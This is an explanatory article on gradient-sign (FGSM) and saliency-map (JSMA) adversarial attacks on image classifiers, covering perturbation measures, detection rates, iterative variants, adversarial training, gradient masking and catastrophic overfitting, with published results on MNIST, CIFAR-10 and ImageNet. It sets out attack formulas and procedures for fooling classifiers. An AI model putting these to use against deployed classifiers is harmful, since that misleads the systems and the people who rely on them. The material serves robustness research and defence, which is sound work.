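# Gradient-sign and saliency-map adversarial attacks: perturbation size, visibility, detection and computing cost

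## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The best-known cases are images, such as a handwritten digit that people still read correctly but a neural network misreads. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the term to around 2014, though researchers were already fooling spam filters with altered e-mails in 2004.

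*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an early method of making such inputs, the fast gradient sign method, or gradient-sign attack. It shifts every feature of the input by the same small amount in a single step. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced another early method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or saliency-map attack. It instead makes large changes to a few features, two at a time, until the classifier outputs a class the attacker chose in advance.

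### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes features and returns one score per class. For an image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels (three per pixel in colour), commonly on a scale from 0 to 1. Most neural networks end with a softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

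The function also contains adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. For every training input, a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct answer. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct class, which is close to 0 when that score is near 1 and grows as the score falls towards 0. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input feature. The list of these rates of change is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

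In a toy example of the calculation, an image has four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4), and a classifier chooses between two classes, A and B, where A is correct. The classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights (−2, 1, 3, −1), adds the products and subtracts 2, which gives 0.6. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns 0.6 into a score of 0.65 for A, leaving 0.35 for B.

Backpropagation finds the gradient by working back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying rates of change (the chain rule of calculus). In the toy classifier, there are only two rates to multiply for each pixel. The loss changes at a rate of about −0.35 per unit of the weighted sum, and the weighted sum changes at a rate of −2 per unit of the first pixel, so the loss rises at a rate of about 0.7 as the first pixel gets brighter. The same multiplication for all four pixels gives roughly (0.7, −0.35, −1.1,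 0.35). Brightening the first and fourth pixels therefore increases the loss, and so does darkening the second and third. A deep network has more layers and so more rates to multiply, but one backward pass still gives the derivatives for every input feature.

The gradient-sign attack needs only the loss gradient, which has one number for each input feature. The saliency-map attack needs the derivative of every class score with respect to every feature, which Papernot and McDaniel's group called the forward derivative. With 784 pixels and ten classes, the forward derivative has 7,840 numbers, compared with 784 for the loss gradient.

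### What the attacker wants and knows

Researchers differ somewhat on how broadly to define "adversarial example". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some original. Many papers use it more narrowly, for a restricted change to an input that the model had classified correctly. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also includes similarity to the original in its definition. The gradient-sign and saliency-map attacks both fit the narrower sense, since each starts from an ordinary input x and produces an altered input x′. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation.

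An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong class, which is harder when there are ten or a thousand classes. In their original forms, the gradient-sign attack is untargeted and the saliency-map attack is targeted, so their success rates are not directly comparable. However, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists both attacks as usable in either mode.

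In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores or just a class label. The gradient-sign and saliency-map attacks are white-box methods as they stand, because they need gradients, which are available only to someone who can look inside the model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to attack a model using only the labels it returns. The attacker sends inputs to the hidden model, trains a substitute model on the resulting labels, and runs a white-box attack on the substitute. This relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to fool another. Transferability is measured as the share of those examples that the second model also misclassifies.

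### Four measures of size

There are several reasonable ways to put a number on a perturbation, and they can rank the same two perturbations differently. Four matter here:

- **L0** is the number of features that changed, however large the changes.
- **L1** is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- **L2** is the Euclidean length: square each change, add the squares and take the square root.
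- **L∞** is the largest single change.

The four-pixel image shows how these measures differ. A gradient-sign attack with a step size (ε) of 0.1 changes every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score for class A, which produces (0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5). The score drops from 0.65 to 0.48, and the classifier switches to B. A saliency-map-style attack instead picks the two pixels that most favour B when brightened, the first and the fourth, and sets both to 1. This produces (1, 0.7, 0.9, 1) and lowers the score for A to 0.17. The middle column of the table adds a gradient-sign attack with a step size of 0.4.

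| Measure | Every pixel by 0.1 | Every pixel by 0.4 | Two pixels set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| L1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| L2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Changing two pixels is the smallest of the three perturbations by number of pixels changed, but the largest by L2 and L∞. Its rank by L1 depends on the step size.

Each attack limits only one of these quantities. The gradient-sign attack limits L∞ through its step size. The saliency-map attack limits L0, which its inventors expressed as a percentage of all features and called distortion. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) and *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) both classify the attacks this way. Neither attack controls L1 or L2 directly. The gradient-sign attack also doesn't look for the smallest change that would work, and Carlini and Wagner stress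 that its designers built it for speed.

Published figures are not always directly comparable, because conventions differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once in L0 if any of its three colour values changed, whereas counting each value as a separate feature would give up to three. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for testing robustness, divides the L1 sum by the number of features, so its figure is an average change per feature. Some authors give pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, so a step of 0.1 on the smaller scale is about 25 levels of brightness on theirs.

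None of the four distance measures captures what people see. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one. A change of 0.1 to every pixel may look like faint grain, and two pixels at full brightness may look like dust, but arithmetic alone can't determine which a viewer would notice first.

### Three meanings of "detectable"

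The word "detectable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the perturbation is so strong that the image is no longer *recognisable*, meaning that people can't identify its content. It can mean that the image is still recognisable but the alteration is *noticeable*, meaning that people can see that something has changed. Or it can mean that a *detector*, an automatic test, flags the input, regardless of what people see.

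Gilmer and colleagues use the attacker's needs to distinguish between keeping content recognisable and keeping a change from being noticed. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border. The alteration can be obvious as long as the match stays watchable. Other attackers need an input that arouses no suspicion, but looking innocent on its own is still a weaker requirement than being indistinguishable from the original when the two are seen together. Wiyatno and colleagues similarly distinguish imperceptible changes from inconspicuous ones, which may be visible but do not look suspicious.

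Earlier papers defined the attacker's aim more loosely. In 2015, Papernot and McDaniel's group offered "correctly classified" by humans and "not distinguishable" by humans as alternatives, although a digit covered in bright specks can easily meet the first condition and fail the second.

The two standard measures of an automatic detector are its detection rate, the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a score and flag inputs that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. A detection rate quoted without its false positive rate is close to meaningless, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Xu and colleagues set their threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for tuning exceed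 it.

Even a 5% false positive rate can be high. Suppose that 10 inputs in every 10,000 are adversarial and that a detector catches nine of them. It also flags about 500 harmless inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Xu and colleagues argue that when most inputs are benign, a detector with many false positives is useless for much security work.

Xu and colleagues normally calculate the detection rate over only the adversarial inputs that fool the classifier. An attack that often fails can therefore have a high detection rate based on few images.

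### The test images

Nearly all the experiments on these two attacks use one or more of three public image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour images. The version of ImageNet that Xu and colleagues used has 1.2 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and researchers usually scale them to 224×224 pixels before classifying them.

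| Collection | Image size | Classes | Features | L2 size if every feature moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 | 784 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 | 3,072 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 1,000 | 150,528 | 38.8 |

The last column follows from the definition of L2, under which changing each of n features by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√n. The same ε gives a much larger L2 on a photograph than on a digit because the photograph has more features. L1 grows even faster, in proportion to n. Comparisons of L1 or L2 across datasets are of little use unless they account for the number of features.

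Goodfellow and colleagues point out that MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel standing for ink or no ink. Some of the changes that the gradient-sign attack calls for would darken a pixel already at 0 or brighten one already at 1, and these have no effect once the software clips the values to the valid range. When Xu and colleagues ran the attack, it altered 56% of the pixels in MNIST digits and 99.7% in CIFAR-10 pictures, so saying that it changes "every feature" is nearly exact for colour pictures but an overstatement for digits.

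### The claim under test

The gradient-sign attack is often described as fast but easy to detect, and the saliency-map attack as slow but making smaller changes. This description comes from two sentences in the 2016 paper on black-box attacks by Papernot, Goodfellow and others, the two of whom had each led the work on one of the attacks. Papernot and colleagues wrote that the gradient-sign attack suits the fast crafting of many adversarial examples, with "relatively large perturbations thus potentially easier to detect", and that the saliency-map attack "reduces perturbations at the expense of a greater computing cost".

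The original is more cautious than the summary because it includes the words "relatively" and "potentially". Papernot and colleagues did not specify who or what does the detecting, but they probably meant people rather than software, since they had just written that a larger step size makes the examples easier for humans to detect. They also did not specify the measure by which the saliency-map attack reduces perturbations. On the four-pixel image, the claim is true for L0, true for L1 only at the larger step size, and false for L2 and L∞ at both step sizes.

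## The gradient-sign attack on digits and photographs

Before the gradient-sign attack, researchers made adversarial examples by running a slow numerical search for every image, which made it hard to produce them in bulk. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this search by treating the loss as a linear function of the input, because the worst small change to a linear function has a simple formula.

### Deriving the formula

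Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x whose correct class is y. The attacker wants the perturbation η that raises J the most while moving no feature by more than ε. A deep network offers no formula for the exact answer, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its linear approximation around x:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). Each feature has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can deal with the features one at a time. The largest value that gᵢηᵢ can take is ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when feature i moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. Doing this for every feature gives the attack:

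η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. If the linear approximation holds, no perturbation within the limit raises the loss more than the gradient-sign perturbation.

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the limit is on L∞. With a limit on L2, the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient, so features with steeper slopes would move further. With a limit on L1, all of the change would go into the single feature with the steepest slope until that feature reached the end of its range. The saliency-map attack behaves more like this L1 case.

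For logistic regression the attack is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the same ε raises the loss more. In the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, the pixels affect the loss only through their weighted sum, and the loss rises whenever that sum falls. The weights have absolute values of 2, 1, 3 and 1, so with ε = 0.1 the sum can fall by at most 0.7, from 0.6 to −0.1, and the gradient-sign attack achieves this. The linear approximation gives the right direction but underestimates the rise in loss, at about 0.25 instead of about 0.31, because the loss curves upwards. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the attack to a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

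In a deep network, both the size of the loss increase and the direction are approximate. Wiyatno and colleagues add that raising the loss by a given amount doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, since a confident classifier may become much less confident without changing its answer.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. With n features and weights of average absolute value m, a gradient-sign perturbation shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to n, even though no feature changes by more than ε.

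An ImageNet photograph has n = 150,528 features. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each feature shifts the score by 0.00007. The shifts add up to about 10.5 if they all go the same way, but if their signs are random, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.03 (0.00007 times the square root of 150,528). A score of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence under the logistic function. The aligned shifts would lower that to 0.4%, while the random ones would barely change it.

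These two perturbations are the same size by all four measures and differ only in their pattern of signs. Size alone is therefore a weak predictor of how much a perturbation will harm a classifier.

With 784 features, the same weights and step size would shift the score by about 0.05. This is one reason to expect attacks on digits to need a larger ε than attacks on photographs, although a network with fewer inputs may learn larger weights.

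### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on several kinds of classifier. A shallow softmax classifier has a single layer of weights. A maxout network has several layers, and each of its units outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

| Images | Classifier | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
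|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A step of 0.25 is large, a quarter of the full range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that a classifier of near-binary images should cope with changes of that size, and that people can still read the digits. For CIFAR-10, they preprocessed the images so that the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the step is about a fifth of a standard deviation and is not on the 0-to-1 scale.

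In the best-known example, the network GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after a perturbation with ε = 0.007. This ε is also on the network's own scale, where it matches the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. One image is not enough to tell how often the attack works at this size.

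Goodfellow and colleagues took their results as evidence that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Designers favour components that behave linearly because they make training easier, and the εmn argument then applies. Others had suspected nearly the opposite, that networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers between the training examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε step by step on one digit, the class scores moved along nearly straight segments and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. The RBF network, which is not linear in this way, still misclassified over half the images, but with almost no confidence.

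Carlini and Wagner later found supporting evidence with a different attack. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the target class's raw score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Linearity probably explains much, but not all, of why adversarial examples work. Wiyatno and colleagues list several rival explanations, including that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data, and in 2019 they still considered the question open.

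### One large step or many small ones

Networks are not exactly linear, so a larger step does not always do more damage, and splitting it into smaller steps can improve the attack. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the network Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their smallest step, 2 brightness levels out of 255, halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant until the step reached 32 levels, and fell towards zero only at much larger steps, which also made the images unrecognisable to people.

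The likely reason is curvature, since the gradient describes the slope at the original image and the slope can be quite different a short distance away. A step of 32 levels moves every pixel in a direction that may have been right only for the first few levels.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small gradient-sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

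x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the size of each small step. The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. They set α to one brightness level and took 20 steps when ε was 16 levels. When ε was below 48 levels, the repeated steps fooled Inception v3 more often than the single step did.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure with a random starting point inside the ε limit. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, credit its standard form to Madry and colleagues. The attacker may also run it from several starting points and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss. Both methods need one gradient calculation per step, while the single-step attack needs only one in total.

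### Aiming at a chosen class

The original attack is untargeted. To aim at a particular class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct answer and moves to lower it:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) often used as the target t the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This class is usually very different from the true one, whereas an untargeted attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, may only change one breed of sled dog into another. A single step of 2 to 16 levels towards the least likely class lowered Inception v3's accuracy from 78% to about 30%. The drop in accuracy includes every error, whether or not the network's output was t.

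Carlini and Wagner counted only successful attacks. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class and recorded a failure only if no ε worked. They targeted the easiest wrong class, a random wrong class, and the hardest wrong class. On ImageNet, they used an untargeted attack as the easiest case and the least likely class as the hardest.

| Target | MNIST, one step | MNIST, repeated | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, repeated | ImageNet, one step | ImageNet, repeated |
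|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 42% | 100% | 51% | 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Hardest | 0% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 98% |

Changing an image in a single step along one direction nearly always produces some wrong class, but seldom a chosen one when there are 1,000 classes. Repeated steps almost remove this difference in success rate because the attack can adjust its direction at each step, and they also need smaller changes. For random targets on MNIST, the average ε was 0.26 for one step and 0.19 for repeated steps, and on ImageNet it was 0.064 and 0.01. These averages exclude failed attacks, which were common with one step.

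A fair comparison with the saliency-map attack uses the targeted version of the gradient-sign attack, which is far weaker than the original error rates of 89.4% and 99.9% suggest.

### Training on the attack, and masked gradients

Because the attack takes little computation, a developer can generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly, which is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and on gradient-sign versions of them. The maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and a larger network trained this way also made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary digits. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, which again suggests that a perturbation's direction matters much more than its size.

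When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, the training helped against single steps but very little against repeated ones. After training on images altered by a single step towards the least likely class, Inception v3 classified 74% of such images correctly at a step of 16 levels, up from about 30%. Against repeated steps of the same kind, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

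When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a model with the original, untargeted version of the attack, it was more accurate on the attacked images (about 87%) than on the clean ones (77%), although a working attack should lower accuracy. They concluded that the model had learned to recognise the correct label from the perturbation, which depends on that label. They called this label leaking and advised against using the gradient-sign attack with the true label to measure robustness.

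Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained this failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training can reach the same low loss on gradient-sign examples in two ways. The network can become robust to all small perturbations, or its loss surface can become so sharply curved around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces weak perturbations. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which the model is still vulnerable but an attacker can no longer use the gradient to find where.

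Their measurements on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained fit this account. They compared the perturbation from a single step with the one from an iterative attack, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was larger after adversarial training, so the loss surface had not gone flat. Even on the ordinary network, the low similarity means that one step and many steps perturb a photograph in quite different directions.

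Tramèr and colleagues also found a way around the masking that takes little computation. Their attack first takes a small random step to leave the curved region, then uses the rest of ε for a gradient-sign step. It was more effective than the original attack at the same total size, on networks with and without adversarial training.

Gradients can also disappear through rounding. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network so that its softmax outputs are extremely close to 0 or 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradients were then so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounded them to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the gradient-sign attack left the image unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks still fooled the distilled networks every time.

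### What researchers use it for now

Researchers now mostly test robustness with stronger attacks than the gradient-sign attack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) evaluate more than twenty training methods using PGD with up to 50 steps, AutoAttack (a standard suite of several attacks) and one other attack, but not the gradient-sign attack. The gradient-sign attack is still useful as a quick check alongside PGD, because a large gap between the two results is a sign of masked gradients.

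In recent research, the gradient-sign attack is used mainly in training. Adversarial training with PGD repeats a multi-step attack on every batch of images, and using a single step avoids most of that computation. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a small change could make single-step training effective, which researchers had long thought impossible. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD. Plain gradient-sign training gave 85% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Starting each step from a random point within the ε limit gave almost the same clean accuracy and 44% under attack. PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 51% under attack but took more than five times as long.

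Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack. The random start only partly prevents this. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) showed that it fails at larger ε, and attributed its benefit to making the perturbations shorter on average, so that the linear approximation stays accurate. In experiments reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

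Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse almost batch by batch. In one run of plain gradient-sign training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. In a run with more frequent checkpoints, it fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. There was almost no warning in the training loss. Pan also found that robustness measured with three-step PGD rose during the collapse, reaching 86%. Using several steps therefore does not protect against masked gradients if the steps are too few.

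Researchers explain catastrophic overfitting in several ways. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, point to the fixed step size. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 did well against gradient-sign steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255, so it had learned to handle particular distances but not all the smaller ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar ten years earlier and recommended drawing ε at random for each image. Teymourian and colleagues also vary the step, up to a limit that depends on how curved the loss surface is. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern to which a network has learned to give a fixed response. This resembles label leaking. Pan emphasises the weights, which drift in a direction that destroys robustness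 but hardly affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. These explanations are compatible, and all of them would fit the two ways of reaching a low loss that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

The remedies now work fairly well. In Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-10, plain gradient-sign training reached 37% accuracy under AutoAttack, and only because the benchmark keeps the best version of each network from before any collapse. The best single-step methods reached about 50%, matching the best PGD training, and took roughly 40% as long. Pan's later method, which resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops sharply, also reached 50%, with no collapse in four runs. Pan calculates that four runs can't rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't rescue plain gradient-sign training, whose averaged weights drift too.

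Researchers have since applied single-step training to sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that softened labels and a modified loss greatly narrow the gap between single-step and 20-step training for these attacks too.

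## The saliency-map attack on handwritten digits

Sparse attacks began with the saliency-map attack. Papernot and colleagues wanted to change as few features as possible, partly because some inputs, such as malware programs, are harder to alter than images. Their original experiments used handwritten digits. Researchers have since used the attack on other kinds of data, as in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025).

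### Scoring the pixels

Papernot and colleagues first illustrated the idea on a tiny network with two inputs, which they trained to output 1 only when both inputs round to 1. For inputs of 1 and 0.37, the output was 0.11. Raising the second input to 0.43, which still rounds to 0, changed the output to 0.95. The derivative of the output is very large in this region and small when either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change to an input will greatly change the output.

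The attack computes a deep network's forward derivative by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the pixels to the class scores.

Let Zⱼ be the network's score for class j, and let t be the class the attacker wants. The attack needs two numbers for each pixel i:

aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ,  bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

The first is the rate at which the target's score rises as the pixel gets brighter. The second is the same rate for all the other classes' scores added together. The adversarial saliency map combines them into one value per pixel:

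S(x, t)[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ·|bᵢ| otherwise

The condition on aᵢ rules out pixels that would lower the target's score if brightened. The condition on bᵢ rules out pixels that would raise the other classes' total, because the classifier outputs the target class only when that class has the highest score. The attacker ranks the remaining pixels by multiplying the two rates. To find pixels to darken, the attacker reverses both inequalities.

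For digits, the attack applies this rule to pairs of pixels and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and choose the best pair.
3. Set both pixels to 1 and remove them from the list of available pixels.
4. Classify the new image, and stop if the network outputs the target class, the attack has reached its distortion limit or no pixels are left.

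### Why the attack chooses pairs

Very few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel meets one condition by a wide margin but narrowly fails the other, because the first slightly raises the others' total and the second slightly lowers the target's score. Their summed derivatives are 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 for the target and 0.1 − 6 = −5.9 for the others, so the pair meets both conditions, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

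The pair score adds the two pixels' derivatives, so it doesn't measure how the pixels interact. Scoring pairs helps by loosening a strict rule, so that one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. Larger groups would loosen the rule further, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly with group size.

Later experiments differ on whether pairs are necessary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, replaced the score with one without conditions and found that choosing single pixels worked as well as choosing pairs. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, kept the conditions in a modified form and got better results with pairs. CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, also uses pairs (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans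 v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*).

### Derivatives before the softmax

Papernot and colleagues used the derivatives of the ten raw scores fed into the softmax, rather than those of its output probabilities. They explained that the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which make the saliency map less accurate. Carlini and Wagner later measured this effect in one softmax-based loss, whose gradient averaged about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example.

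The choice also determines whether the two conditions are distinct. Probabilities add up to 1, so if brightening a pixel raises the target's probability, the other classes' total must fall by the same amount. bᵢ therefore always equals −aᵢ, the two conditions become one, and the score is aᵢ squared. Raw scores have no fixed total, so brightening a pixel can raise all ten at once. With raw scores, the attack therefore has to check both conditions, and pixels like those in the worked example can exist.

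Using raw scores may force the attacker to change more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, ran the attack with raw scores and with probabilities on an undefended digit classifier, counting only the target class that took the fewest rounds for each image. The attack changed 52.0 pixels on average with raw scores and 17.9 with probabilities. On a network trained with defensive distillation, however, the version with probabilities succeeded only 0.1% of the time, because its gradients had vanished. The version with raw scores still fooled the network every time, changing 37.1 pixels on average.

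### Full jumps and no backtracking

Papernot and colleagues set θ, the amount added to each chosen pixel, to +1, which brings the pixel to full brightness. They wanted to change as few pixels as possible, and the attack changed more when they used smaller or negative values. A pixel at full brightness can't get any brighter, so the attack can drop it from the search, which leaves fewer pairs to score in the next round.

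As with large gradient-sign steps, the derivative may be a poor guide to such a big change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error when a pixel makes a full jump. For a grey pixel, the derivative's prediction of how the jump will change the gap between the correct class and its closest rival can be wrong by up to λ/2, where λ is the fastest rate at which the derivative can change as the pixel's value changes. If the predicted change is a drop of 1 and λ is 4, the true change could be anything from a drop of 3 to a rise of 1.

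Measurements in the same paper suggest that such errors are common. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on an ordinary network it was slightly negative. These figures come from late in a long search, which had probably already used the most obvious pixels, so the derivative may predict effects more accurately in the saliency-map attack's first few rounds. The attack also recomputes the forward derivative after changing each pair of pixels, which stops uncorrected errors from building up.

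Papernot and colleagues describe the saliency-map attack as a best-first search without backtracking. A pixel turned white in the first round stays white even if later choices make it unnecessary, so the attack can succeed without finding the fewest possible changes.

More recent attacks show how much a search can gain by revising its choice of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces an attack that repeatedly swaps pixels in and out and keeps a swap only if it helps. With 20 pixels to change, it left 3% to 12% of images correctly classified on the nine resistant networks. GreedyPixel, which fixes its order of pixels at the start, left 48% to 69%. Unlike GreedyPixel, the saliency-map attack updates its ranking each round, so this gap probably overstates how much it loses by not revising earlier choices.

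Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel open to change and then excluding the least useful ones for as long as the attack still succeeds. When Combey and colleagues ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed an average of 25 features. The saliency-map attack, run on the full set of correctly classified test images, changed an average of 46 in its successful attempts.

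The attack can also use smaller jumps, which change more pixels but reduce the L2 size of the perturbation. Wiyatno and Xu tested a variant of the attack on digits with full jumps, and then with steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel. The average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the average L2 size fell from 3.04 to 1.71. They also noticed, without a formal test, that digits altered in smaller steps looked more like the originals. *ARMOR* (2026), which combines several attacks to fool classifiers that label images real or fake, uses this smaller-step form, with a step size set by the user and a limit on the change to each pixel.

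### Results on 270,000 attempts

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version had two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 500 units and a softmax output. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

The attack was first run on one image of each digit, with each of the nine other digits as a target and no limit on distortion. All 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest changed two pixels (0.26% of the image) and the hardest changed 108 (13.78%). The attack was also run on a completely black image, once for each of the ten digits. The white pixels it added formed a clearly recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the saliency map does identify some of the features people use to recognise digits. The network also classified the other six images as their target digits, though people would not easily read them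 that way.

The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, with every image aimed at all nine wrong classes, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The distortion limit was set at 14.5%, which allows changes to 112 pixels over 56 rounds, because higher limits hardly improved the success rate.

| Version | Attempts | Success rate | Average distortion when successful |
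|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 270,000 | 97.10% | 4.02% |
| Darkening | 9,000 | 64.7% | 3.62% |

A distortion of 4.02% means changing about 32 of the 784 pixels, which takes about 16 rounds. The success rate was 97.05% both on images the network had trained on and on images it had never seen, so memorised training examples were no harder to attack. The average distortion rises to 4.44% when failed attempts are included, most of which ran up to the limit.

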